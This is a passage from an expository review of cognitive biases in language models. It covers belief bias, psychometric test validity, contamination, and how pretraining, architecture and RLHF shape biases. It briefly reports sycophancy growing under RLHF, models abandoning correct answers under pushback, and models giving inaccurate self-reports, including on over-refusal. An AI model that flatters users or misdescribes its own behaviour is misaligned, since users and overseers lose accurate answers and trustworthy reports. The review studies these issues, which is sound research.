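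Many entrants added other software to prevent bias, so this doesn't mean that the underlying models were free of it. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) got a perfect score on the main test by converting each syllogism to a standard form and looking it up in a table of the 24 valid forms. Kartáč and colleagues used a small reasoning model, Qwen3 4B, to translate sentences into logical formulas and a separate program to check the proof. On their own validation problems, this system was 96% accurate with a content effect of 2.3, compared with 84% and 14.7 when the same model judged the syllogisms by itself.

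The competition's measure of the content effect has a problem similar to that of the previous study. Half of the measure is the difference in accuracy between valid and invalid arguments, so a model that always answered "invalid" would have a content effect of 50 without being influenced by belief. Some of the training data was also mislabelled. In one argument, the premises are that all animals are flightless and all birds are animals, and the conclusion is that no birds can fly. This argument is valid, but the dataset labelled it invalid, so a model that rejected it because birds can fly would have been marked correct for showing belief bias.

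### Does reasoning prevent the error?

In *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave respondents a series of comparisons, such as trucks being larger than windmills, and asked which of two other items in the series was larger. Because respondents choose between two items, a general reluctance to say "valid" can't distort the results. If they do worse when the comparisons contradict real life, the content must have influenced them.

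In one experiment, 99 people answered questions based on comparisons that ranked nine animals by weight. They were less accurate when the ranking was scrambled than when it matched the real one, particularly if the right answer contradicted what they knew. The researchers then tested language models on topics such as the populations of countries and US states. When the models answered directly, they were more accurate with the real order than with the reverse order in 81 of 110 combinations of model and topic. Models with the best knowledge of a topic tended to be the least accurate when its order was reversed. Letting the models write out more reasoning improved accuracy on the reversed problems in 98 of the 110 combinations, and questions that required more steps needed more written reasoning.

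Step-by-step reasoning does not always help, because a model can write a bad argument for the answer it already favours. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that step-by-step answers frequently showed the same belief bias as direct ones. In one example, a model concluded that no birds are cows from premises that established only that some mammals aren't birds. The conclusion is true, but the premises don't rule out a bird being a cow.

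Poddar and colleagues found that asking models to reason step by step had no overall benefit, because it corrected about as many answers as it spoiled. But their prompt also told the models to respond with exactly one word, so some may not have written out any reasoning. Training a model to reason did not always help either. Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking accepted only 43% of valid arguments, compared with 89% for the version without reasoning training. The corrected figures show that the model was reluctant to accept arguments in general, whether or not their conclusions were believable.

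The best models in 2025 got near-perfect results on syllogisms, so today's leading models are unlikely to fail often on ordinary ones. Belief is more likely to matter in longer arguments, where a model has more chances to overlook a gap in the reasoning, but tests with syllogisms can't measure the effect there.

### When is it sensible to use background knowledge?

Logic tests tell people to assume that the premises are true, which they rarely have a reason to do elsewhere. Evans et al. (2015) argue in *Uncertain deduction* that this instruction is a poor match for real-world reasoning and usually takes special training to follow. Probability theory supports their point. If two premises together imply a conclusion, the probability that both are true can't be higher than the probability of the conclusion, so disbelief in the conclusion is a good reason to reject a premise. For example, someone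 who thinks there is a 1% chance that all ceramics are biomass fuel should give two premises that imply it at most a 1% chance of both being true.

An unbelievable conclusion can be evidence that an argument is invalid. A mathematician who starts from accepted facts and derives that 1 equals 2 knows that one of the steps is wrong before finding which one.

Strict logic can also give answers that few people would accept. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 200 arguments, many of which standard logic and everyday judgement treat differently. In one, the premise is that 2 + 2 does not equal 5, and the conclusion is that if 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside. Standard logic counts this as valid because it treats any "if" statement with a false first part as true. The four reasoning models tested nearly always accepted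 such arguments.

Telling the models to judge as people would in everyday life helped only partly. The two GPT-OSS models still gave the formal-logic answer about as often as the everyday one. Ozeki and colleagues took the everyday answers from the literature in logic and linguistics rather than from a survey, so the exact size of the gap between the models and people is uncertain. But the study shows that a model can avoid belief bias and still misjudge what a person means by "follows".

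Background knowledge doesn't justify judging an argument by its conclusion when the question is whether the premises support that conclusion. A scientist reviewing a paper needs to notice that the experiment doesn't show its conclusion, even if she is confident the conclusion is true. Suppose she gives a drug an 80% chance of working, or odds of 4 to 1, and then reads a study too flawed to provide any evidence. If she overlooks the flaws because the result seems right, and treats the result as three times as likely if the drug works as if it doesn't, her odds become 12 to 1 and the probability rises to 92%. She has counted the same belief twice, first as a reason to trust the study and then as evidence from the study.

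Language models make a related error when they revise their beliefs. *DERELAB* (2026) tested how models respond to evidence against what they already believe and found significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning.

The defence also fails for hypothetical questions. An engineer who asks what would happen if a valve failed needs an answer that assumes it has failed, even if the valve is very reliable. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) notes that models often return to real-world facts when a hypothetical premise contradicts them.

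Finally, background beliefs can be wrong. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested models on 40 cases from published research on the effects of public policies. The models could use what they knew about causes and effects, but they failed when the evidence contradicted the intuitive answer. A model that judges evidence by whether its conclusion sounds right will miss these counterintuitive findings, which are the ones its user most needs to know.

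## Do tests made for people measure the same thing in a model?

Tests of belief bias carry over to models fairly well, because a syllogism has the same correct answer whether a person or a model answers it. Questionnaires about one's own habits, which researchers use to measure the bias blind spot, carry over much less well.

A test has test validity if it measures what its designers say it measures. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes this from reliability, which is the consistency of a test's results. A test needs to be reliable, but a reliable test can still lack test validity. Head size, for example, is easy to measure consistently but would be a useless test of intelligence.

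*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) gives two reasons why a test made for people may not be meaningful for a model. Psychologists calibrate their tests on a particular population, such as English-speaking adults, which doesn't include models. The trait being tested may also depend on having a body and a social life, in which case a model may not have it in the same form.

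Both objections are stronger for personality traits than for reasoning errors. A model that accepts an invalid argument has made a mistake, and we don't need calibration to show that. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, add that tests made for people suit systems designed to produce human-like language. That is a good reason to look for human errors in models, but it doesn't show that a particular test finds them.

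### Is the model playing a participant?

The sample survey prompts in Zhou and colleagues' paper begin with "Please act like a participant in this survey". A model that followed this instruction literally would give the answers a typical person gives, including the mistakes. GPT-4o's errors on the syllogisms might therefore come from imitating people rather than from faulty reasoning.

Other results from the same benchmark make this unlikely as a general explanation. All six models in the appendix scored 1.00 on the Cognitive Reflection Test, whereas a model accurately imitating a participant would have got most of the puzzles wrong. The instruction could still strongly affect self-ratings, where there is no correct answer for the model to give instead of playing its role.

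In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) varied the role they gave the models. They gave 1,648 people six decision problems through a chatbot, then had models simulate those people. Some problems tested framing effects, in which the wording of the options changes the choice, and others tested status quo bias, a preference for the current arrangement. In one prompt, they told the model only that it was a participant in a research study. In a second, they told it to answer as naturally as a human participant would in everyday life, and in a third, they told it to be "highly susceptible to cognitive biases".

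They measured each bias with Cohen's h, which compares the proportions of people choosing an option under two versions of a problem:

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

A change from 50% to 54% gives an h of 0.08, and a change from 3% to 100% gives about 2.8. These were some of the results for GPT-4.1 after a short, easy conversation:

| | People | Participant | Natural human | Highly susceptible |
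|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment (status quo) | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 2.77 |
| Budget (status quo) | 0.78 | 1.50 | 0.99 | 2.78 |
| Risky choice (framing) | 0.21 | 1.77 | 1.25 | 0.69 |
| Travel choice (framing) | 0.23 | 2.22 | 2.09 | 0.35 |

The third prompt produced a very large status quo bias in the investment problem, where people showed almost none. It also made both framing effects smaller, so telling a model to be biased doesn't increase every bias. Switching between the first two prompts changed the result for the risky choice by more than the size of the effect in people.

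GPT-4.1 still made biased choices when it was given only the problem, with no role or earlier conversation. The role can therefore change the size of a bias without being its only source.

A less explicit role had a much smaller effect in *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026), which tested 12 older models with one sentence added to the start of the prompt. Asking the model to think of itself as a rational investor raised the rate of rational answers by 4.3% on questions about preferences and 3.3% on questions about beliefs. Asking it to think of itself as an ordinary retail investor lowered the rate by 3.9% on preferences and had no clear effect on beliefs. "Act like a participant" is closer to these sentences than to an order to be biased, so its effect on reasoning tests is probably modest. Running the benchmark again without that instruction would show how large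 the effect is.

### What does a model describe when it rates itself?

A person rating how often they follow the crowd can recall past purchases and changes of opinion, but a chat model normally starts a conversation with no record of earlier ones. When the survey asks a model about "you", the word could mean an imagined survey participant, the neural network, or the assistant character that developers trained the network to produce.

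The questions may be at fault, because psychologists wrote them about human life. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) tested this by writing 300 new items about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unnecessary disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers formed five scales with reliabilities of at least 0.93, above the usual standard of 0.70.

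Contreras then compared the models' self-ratings with ratings of their behaviour by 151 people who read samples of their responses. The average correlation was 0.09, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For caution, the trait that people rated most consistently, it was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 rated itself far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Only wordiness showed a moderate correlation, at 0.40, and with 25 models even that could be due to chance. The bias blind spot questionnaire's reliability of 0.86 in people is therefore weak evidence that it measures the same thing in models.

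A model's self-ratings may not even be about that model. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations. In one, they measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user pushed back, separately for each school or university subject. A model with good self-knowledge should predict the subjects in which it gives in most often. The average correlations between predicted and actual behaviour across the nine evaluations were as follows:

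| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, shown the exact questions | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the questions but asked about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models, shown the questions and asked about themselves | 0.35 |

Models predicted their own behaviour no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that these predictions reflect a theory of how AI assistants behave rather than self-knowledge.

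The one consistent effect of asking about "you" was that models predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for "capable AI agents in general". This resembles the blind spot that the students in Pronin's research showed when they compared themselves with their classmates. But "agents in general" may not mean the 12 models in the study, and the evaluations covered conduct, such as lying under pressure, more than errors of judgement.

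Models sometimes rate themselves less favourably than they behave. In *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026), questionnaire answers and behaviour differed by 22.7 percentage points on average. The gap was largest for emotional impulsiveness, where models often described themselves as more impulsive than they were. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found that for several traits, the more strongly models agreed with a statement, the less their behaviour matched it.

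The best defence of self-report is that researchers have asked overly general questions. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked 11 models about their intentions and attitudes towards a specific task, such as whether they intended to flip cards carefully in a risky card game. The models then did the task in the same conversation. The correlation between answers and behaviour averaged 0.40 on three tasks, close to the 0.47 typical of people. Answers to questions about broad personality traits predicted almost none of the models' behaviour.

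In separate conversations, this relationship held for some tasks but mostly disappeared for sycophancy, so it came partly from models staying consistent with answers they could still see. On a fourth task, about implicit bias, the relationship was reversed even within one conversation. When a model reported a stronger intention to sort words without bias, it tended to sort them in a more stereotyped way, with a correlation of −0.59.

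Models can also accurately describe some habits that researchers have just trained into them. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which models trained to make risky choices called themselves risk-seeking. In another, by Plunkett and colleagues, GPT-4o learned to weigh the features of a decision in randomly chosen proportions and could then report those proportions fairly accurately. A bias that a model picked up gradually from billions of sentences may be harder for it to report.

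A test of the bias blind spot is partly meant to detect inaccurate self-ratings, so they don't by themselves invalidate it. The problem is that GPT-4o's low self-ratings may reflect a general belief about AI systems rather than a view of itself.

### Has the model seen the questions before?

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or close copies of them. The classic bias tests appear in textbooks, articles and websites, often with the right answer explained. A model could therefore pass a test by repeating an answer from its training data, but still show the bias on an unfamiliar problem.

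Zhou and colleagues checked for this by changing names and numbers in the Cognitive Reflection Test and in tests of two errors about probability, base-rate neglect and the conjunction fallacy. GPT-4o scored 0.882 on both the original and the modified questions, while DeepSeek-V2.5 fell from 0.647 to 0.588. All the scores are multiples of 1/17, so there were probably 17 questions, and DeepSeek-V2.5 got one fewer right on the modified version. Of the eight models tested, three kept the same score, four got one fewer right and one got two more right.

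None of these three tests measured the illusion of control, the bias blind spot or belief bias. The result is mildly reassuring about the benchmark as a whole, but it does not show whether models had seen the syllogisms or the blind spot questionnaire.

The changes were also too small to rule out a memorised method. In one puzzle, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days. It covered half the lake on day 47, which is the answer to the puzzle. The modified version changes 48 days to 24, so the answer is 23. A model that has learned to subtract one would get both right without working anything out. A better check would be to ask when the patch covered a quarter of the lake, since the right answer would then be 22 and subtracting one would give 23.

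Stronger support for the findings on belief bias comes from Lampinen and colleagues and from Bertolazzi and colleagues (2025), who wrote their own problems and still found that belief affected the models' answers. Recalling correct answers from training data would normally hide belief bias, so contamination explains a suspiciously perfect score better than a biased one.

For the bias blind spot, the direction of the error is harder to predict. A model that recognises the questionnaire might repeat the usual human pattern and rate itself as less biased than the average person. Or it might give the fashionable answer, that it is as biased as everyone else. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends rewording an item in several ways without changing its meaning. If a model does much better on the published wording than on the new versions,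 it is probably recalling the test.

### Different answers to the same question

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi asked seven models from 2022 and 2023 to solve 12 classic reasoning problems ten times each. They sorted each model's 120 answers by whether the answer was correct and whether it resembled a human response. The same model often solved a problem on one attempt and reasoned illogically on the next.

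Most of the wrong answers were not the ones people typically give. GPT-3.5 gave the typical human error 22% of the time and a different wrong answer 44% of the time. GPT-4's figures were 4% and 15%. In one problem, a game show contestant chooses one of three doors, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant may then switch. In Llama 2 7B's response, the contestant would lose by staying and win by switching, but the conclusion was that the choice didn't matter.

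These models are long out of date, and their error rates are weak evidence about current ones. The distinction between human-like and other errors is still useful, because a test that counts every wrong answer as bias would have badly overstated human-like bias in GPT-3.5. Tests of belief bias avoid this mistake when they compare believable and unbelievable conclusions, since errors unrelated to believability should be equally common on both.

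Repeating each question solves the problem of inconsistent answers, but it can't correct a question that measures the wrong thing. *The Bias is in the Details* used 2.8 million responses to variations on 220 scenarios, so chance differences between runs hardly affect its results. Its 45 models gave biased answers between 17.8% and 57.3% of the time on average.

### The same problem in three languages

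If a test measures a stable tendency, translating it should not change the result much. In *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models*, Grander, Mosub and Kordova (2026) gave three problems to 169 people and three models in English, Hebrew and Russian. The problems tested confirmation bias and the availability heuristic, which is judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Neither is one of the three biases discussed here, but the results are relevant to all bias tests.

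The confirmation bias problem was a version of Wason's card puzzle set at an airport. Passengers flying abroad must show a passport, and the respondent chooses which of four passengers to check. The correct choices are the one flying to London and the one who has shown only an ID card. The share of correct answers was:

| | English | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 19% | 29% | 49% |
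| GPT-4o | 84% | 88% | 45% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 93% | 95% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-4o would have seemed largely free of this error if tested only in English, but prone to it if tested only in Russian, even though the logic was identical in all three languages. The Russian wording might have caused the drop, although it didn't affect Claude or Gemini.

The differences were even larger on a question about whether "yes" or "no" is the more common word. GPT-4o was right 3% of the time in English, 84% in Hebrew and 92% in Russian. These figures are harder to compare because, in the collections of text that Grander and colleagues used, "no" is more common in English and Hebrew but "yes" is more common in Russian. A model that always answered "yes" would score 0% in English and Hebrew and 100% in Russian, even if its reasoning was the same in all three.

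Grander and colleagues also tried to prevent contamination by telling the models to ignore any knowledge of well-known puzzles and treat each problem as new. An instruction can't remove what a model learned in training, so rewriting the card puzzle as an airport problem was probably the better precaution.

### Is a less biased model a better decision maker?

Even a perfect test of bias might not measure what users care about. In a Nature Machine Intelligence comment, *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) question two assumptions behind efforts to remove biases from models: that biases do people no good, and that a model without them would be neutral.

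Against the first, Dentella and colleagues argue that mental shortcuts often produce satisfactory decisions and that their usefulness depends on the situation. For example, most people prefer a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% death rate, although the two are the same. They accept that this preference is illogical, but suggest that a doctor might reasonably choose the positive description to give a patient hope.

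Their example against the second assumption is a self-driving car that is heading for three pedestrians but could turn and hit one instead. A car with a bias towards inaction would carry straight on. Removing the bias would make it turn, which is also a moral choice. Correcting a bias therefore requires someone to decide the right answer, and people in different cultures or circumstances may disagree about it.

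This argument is convincing for moral dilemmas and matters of preference, but weaker for the biases discussed here, at least when a test has a clear norm. It's hard to see how a wrong answer would help a user who asks whether a conclusion follows from some premises. A model that greatly overestimates its success at software tasks will also mislead anyone who plans around its forecast. Dentella and colleagues would probably reply that confidence can be useful, since people who expect to succeed may try harder. But users can ask a model to attempt a difficult task without first getting a false estimate from it.

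Their title is still correct. A low bias score shows only that the model avoided one kind of mistake on one set of questions. It doesn't show that the model knows the relevant facts, understands what the user wants or gives good advice.

### What a sound test would include

A sound test needs control versions that differ from the main one only in the feature being studied, such as syllogisms with made-up words, a lottery ticket that someone else picked, or questions about another model's errors instead of the model's own. Asking some of the questions without assigning the model a role would also show how much the role affects the answers.

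The questions should also be new, and there should be many of them. Suppose researchers ask n questions k times each. If v is the variance between questions in how often the model gives the biased answer, and w is the average variance between repeats of the same question, the uncertainty in the model's average score is:

standard error = √(v/n + w/(nk))

Repeating questions reduces only the second term. If a model gives the biased answer half the time on average, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points between questions, then v is 0.09 and w is 0.16. Asking 10 questions 100 times each gives a standard error of 9.6 points. Asking 200 questions five times each also takes 1,000 answers, but reduces the standard error to 2.5 points. With a single question, as in the airport problem, the standard error stays at about 30 points however often researchers repeat it. The benchmark's illusion-of-control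 scores have the same weakness because they rest on only one or two questions.

Finally, researchers should state which answer counts as unbiased, and defend that choice, before they see any results. This is easy for a lottery but harder for a business forecast, where experience may improve the odds, or for a self-rating, which needs a named comparison group. If they can't defend a standard for a question, they can still report how models answer it, but they have no grounds for calling the answer biased.

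## Where do the biases come from?

Researchers understand the cause of belief bias better than the causes of the other two. Experiments have traced it to a combination of pretraining and instruction tuning, and there is evidence of how it arises inside a model. One experiment has looked for the source of the illusion of control, but its results were unclear. Explanations of the bias blind spot in models are still hypotheses.

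### Three proposed sources

In their survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) name three root causes of cognitive biases in language models. Models learn to reproduce the errors of judgement in the human text used for pretraining. The architecture of its network can make a model favour some parts of a prompt over others. Training on human preferences can then strengthen biases in the model that the raters share. These causes can act together, so evidence for one doesn't rule out the others.

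If a bias comes from the pretraining text, it should change when the text changes. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou et al., 2026) looked for this in social stereotypes, using more than 780 copies of models saved at different points in training. It measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a sentence such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" than to the same sentence with "diligent". In one small model, OLMo 2 1B, the preference for stereotypes rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining and changed little after that, even during instruction tuning. The models also tended to prefer the stereotypes whose words appeared together more often in the training text, a relationship that was absent at the start of training but clear after 2,000 steps.

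Yahia and colleagues also compared 25 models that differed only in their pretraining text. The models had broadly similar stereotypes, probably because most large collections of web text contain the same associations. A similar study of belief bias could vary how many valid arguments with false conclusions the training text contains.

### What architecture can explain

A bias that comes from a model's architecture should appear no matter what text the model is trained on. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved a result of this kind for causal masking, a rule in most chat models that lets each token use information only from itself and earlier tokens.

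Suppose a prompt has three tokens, and each layer of the network replaces each token's state with an equal average of its own state and those of the tokens before it. After one layer, the third token's state is an equal mix of all three tokens, and the second token's state is half the first token. In the next layer, the third token therefore receives the first token both directly and through the second. The first token makes up 61% of the third token's state after two layers and 79% after three. Wu and colleagues proved that in a simplified network this share approaches 100% as the number of layers grows, even when the averages are weighted unequally.

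Real networks also carry part of each token's state forward unchanged. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) included this in their analysis in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* and found that the first token doesn't necessarily dominate. Instead, a token's influence often follows a U shape, with the start and end of the prompt counting for more than the middle.

This explains why a model might favour the first or last option in a list, but not why it would accept an argument with a true conclusion more readily than one with a false conclusion. The mask works the same way whether the conclusion is true or false, and a network has to learn from text which statements are true. Architecture may affect how strongly that knowledge interferes with logical reasoning, but it can't be the only cause of belief bias.

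### How training on preferences could amplify a bias

The best evidence for the third source would be a bias that grows during RLHF and also appears in the raters' choices. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that raters' inconsistencies in two RLHF datasets were systematic, leaning in particular directions rather than cancelling out. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether a response was harmful.

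Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, describe the usual way of turning raters' choices into a reward. It assumes that each response has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a rater preferring response A to response B is:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r_A − r_B)))

Here β measures how reliably raters choose the response with the higher score, and developers normally use the same β for every comparison. Suppose raters choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one 60% of the time. With β = 1, the confident answer's score is then about 0.41 higher. A chat model trained only to maximise this score would give the confident answer every time, even though raters chose it only 60% of the time. Developers usually reduce this effect by penalising the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

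Something similar may happen with sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites earlier findings that some forms of it grow stronger after RLHF, possibly because raters favour agreeable answers.

### Models before and after tuning

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, tested pretrained models and their tuned versions for belief bias and two decision-making biases. One of the latter, the certainty effect, is a preference for a sure gain over a risky option that is worth more on average. For example, a model chooses between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000, then between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000. Both chances are four times higher in the second pair, so expected utility theory requires a model that prefers the $4,000 gamble in one pair to prefer it in the other. People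 often take the $4,000 gamble in the first pair and the certain $3,000 in the second.

The other, the decoy effect, occurs when an inferior option changes the choice between two better ones. Suppose one phone costs $130 and has a quality rating of 40, while another costs $350 and has a rating of 60. Adding a third phone that costs more than the $350 one and has a lower rating shouldn't make the $350 phone more attractive, but it often does for people.

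For all three biases, Itzhak and colleagues compared a treatment version designed to trigger the bias with a control version that lacked the trigger:

bias score = share of target answers in treatment − share of target answers in control

If a model chooses the $350 phone in 90% of problems with the decoy and 70% without it, its score is 0.20. For belief bias, the control arguments used made-up words such as "zint" and "thade", and the researchers scored valid and invalid arguments separately. The results were:

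| | Decoy, cheaper target | Decoy, dearer target | Certainty | Belief, valid | Belief, invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (davinci) | −0.17 | −0.15 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| text-davinci-002 | −0.08 | −0.13 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.08 | −0.02 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5 | −0.15 | 0.02 | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5 | 0.20 | −0.18 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
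| Mistral 7B Instruct | −0.03 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

The three pretrained models, GPT-3, T5 and Mistral 7B, scored no higher than 0.10 on any bias, while every tuned model scored at least 0.19 on both measures of belief bias. The decoy effect was less consistent. Flan-T5 had a negative score when the target was the more expensive product, partly because it chose that product nearly every time without a decoy, so adding one could hardly increase that share.

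The pretrained models' low bias scores don't prove that they had no bias. In the decoy problems, GPT-3 chose the last option almost every time, whatever the options were, so the results couldn't reveal a bias related to their content. Similarly, the GPT models became more accurate on the logic problems as their belief bias grew. A model probably has to understand an argument to some extent before its beliefs can interfere with its reasoning.

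Mistral's results support this explanation for the certainty effect. When the researchers put unrelated examples of choices in the prompt, the pretrained model's score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the tuned version's 0.29. The examples contained no certainty effect to copy, so the pretrained model probably had the tendency already. Examples did not produce a similar rise in the other pretrained models, so tuning may have added something in those cases.

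The comparison is less informative about RLHF. Itzhak and colleagues describe text-davinci-002 as instruction-tuned and text-davinci-003 as also trained with RLHF. The certainty effect was much stronger in text-davinci-003, but belief bias rose only from 0.19 to 0.21 on valid arguments and from 0.55 to 0.65 on invalid ones. OpenAI did not publish full details of how it trained these models, so other changes may have caused the differences.

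### Swapping the tuning data

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, who had all worked on the 2023 study, tested more directly whether a bias depends on the pretrained model or the tuning data. They used two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two tuning datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. Tulu-2 consists mainly of conversations between a user and an assistant, while Flan covers more than 1,000 language tasks in a question-and-answer format. They tuned each model on each dataset three times, changing only the random seed, which affects details such as the order of the examples. If a bias comes from the tuning data, models tuned on the same data should have similar scores, and if it comes from pretraining, models tuned from the same pretrained model should.

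The researchers tested the 12 resulting models for 32 biases, including belief bias on valid arguments and the illusion of control, but not the bias blind spot. These were the average scores, with the range over the three seeds in brackets:

| | Belief bias, valid arguments | Illusion of control |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo tuned on Tulu-2 | −0.20 (−0.26 to −0.14) | 0.10 (0.01 to 0.17) |
| OLMo tuned on Flan | −0.23 (−0.31 to −0.06) | 0.23 (0.11 to 0.37) |
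| T5 tuned on Tulu-2 | 0.08 (0.06 to 0.10) | −0.01 (−0.09 to 0.08) |
| T5 tuned on Flan | 0.10 (0.09 to 0.11) | 0.12 (−0.03 to 0.40) |

All six OLMo models had negative belief bias scores, meaning they accepted valid arguments with believable conclusions less often than valid arguments with made-up words, the opposite of the human pattern. All six T5 models had positive scores. Swapping the pretrained model changed the average score by about 0.3, while swapping the tuning data changed it by only 0.02 or 0.03.

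Tuning still had a large effect on the size of the bias. The original Flan-T5, which its developers tuned more extensively, scored 0.50, five times the score of the version in this experiment. Before tuning, OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 −0.03, so the difference between them appeared only during tuning. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that pretraining creates a latent bias, which tuning brings out. The experiment did not test how swapping the tuning data affects belief bias on invalid arguments, where the original tuned versions of both models had clearly positive scores (0.53 for OLMo and 0.39 for T5).

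The researchers also compared the models across all 32 biases by treating each model's scores as a point in 32-dimensional space. Models with different pretraining were on average 12% further apart than models with the same pretraining, while the difference for tuning data was only 4%. Pretraining therefore mattered more, but models that shared it were still far from identical. They found the same pattern in six versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other groups had tuned.

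"Pretraining" in this experiment covers more than the text, because T5 and OLMo also differ in size and architecture. T5 reads the whole prompt in both directions before it answers, while OLMo uses causal masking. Llama 2 and Mistral are more alike in design, so architecture is less likely to explain the whole pattern. To isolate the effect of the text, researchers would have to pretrain the same network on different collections, as in the comparison of 25 models by Yahia and colleagues.

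The results for the illusion of control don't point to a clear source. The average score was 0.13 higher with Flan than with Tulu-2 for both pretrained models, and 0.11 higher for OLMo than for T5 with both datasets. But the three versions of T5 tuned on Flan, which differed only in their random seed, scored −0.03, 0.00 and 0.40. With so much variation and only three seeds, chance could explain either difference. The scores also come from the management test by Malberg and colleagues, in which an estimate above 50% isn't always an error.

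### How a model represents validity and plausibility

Bertolazzi and colleagues looked for the cause of belief bias inside the ten open models they had tested on syllogisms. As a model processes a prompt, each layer of its network produces a list of numbers for every token, and these numbers are called the model's internal state. The researchers examined the state at the last token before the model answered.

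One can picture each state as a dot on a map. If the dots for arguments the model calls valid lie mostly to the north-east of the dots for arguments it calls invalid, then north-east is the direction of validity on that map. A real state has thousands of numbers instead of a map's two coordinates, but the researchers can find a direction in the same way, by drawing an arrow from the average "invalid" state to the average "valid" one:

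v_validity = μ_valid − μ_invalid

Here μ is the average state for each answer. The researchers grouped the arguments by the model's own answers, whether or not they were correct. They then asked the models whether single statements, such as "all evergreens are pines", were true in the real world, and calculated a direction for plausibility:

v_plausibility = μ_true − μ_false

Suppose that states had only two numbers, and that the average state was (5, 4) for "valid", (1, 1) for "invalid", (2, 7) for "true" and (2, 2) for "false". The validity direction would be (4, 3) and the plausibility direction (0, 5). Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree, from 1 for the same direction through 0 for unrelated directions to −1 for opposite ones. It multiplies the matching numbers, adds the results and divides by the lengths of the two arrows:

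(4 × 0 + 3 × 5) / (5 × 5) = 0.6

In the two models that Bertolazzi and colleagues describe in most detail, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the similarity between the validity and plausibility directions was between 0.48 and 0.64. The directions were therefore about 50 to 61 degrees apart, so they overlap considerably but aren't the same. For comparison, the researchers calculated directions for whether a request was harmless and whether one category included another. The similarity of these directions to the validity direction was between −0.17 and 0.13, so the overlap between validity and plausibility isn't just a result of asking two-way questions.

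### Does the overlap cause belief bias?

The researchers tested this with activation steering, which means adding a direction to a model's state as it runs. In the two-number example, adding the plausibility direction (0, 5) to the average "invalid" state (1, 1) gives (1, 6), which is 4.5 units from the average "valid" state and 5 units from the average "invalid" one. Steering towards "true" has therefore moved the state closer to "valid", although the argument's logic is the same.

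The real models behaved similarly. When a model had called an argument invalid, the researchers added the plausibility direction, and when it had called the argument valid, they subtracted it. This reversed more than 75% of the answers in at least one layer in nine of the ten models, and about 50% in the tenth, Qwen3-4B. Adding or subtracting the validity direction also changed models' judgements of whether statements were true. The effect was strongest in the later layers and almost absent in the early ones.

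Models with more similar directions also tended to show more belief bias. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, the effect of belief was about 5.6 percentage points larger for each 0.1 increase in similarity. The 95% confidence interval is 1 to 10 points, so the relationship is probably real but its size is uncertain.

Steering shows that plausibility can change a model's judgement of validity, but this intervention is artificial, and a believable conclusion might change the model's internal state much less when the model runs normally. Both "valid" and "true" also express approval, so the two directions might partly represent approval in general. The low similarity for "harmless", another approving answer, counts against this explanation. Researchers could test it further with other pairs, such as "grammatical" and "ungrammatical".

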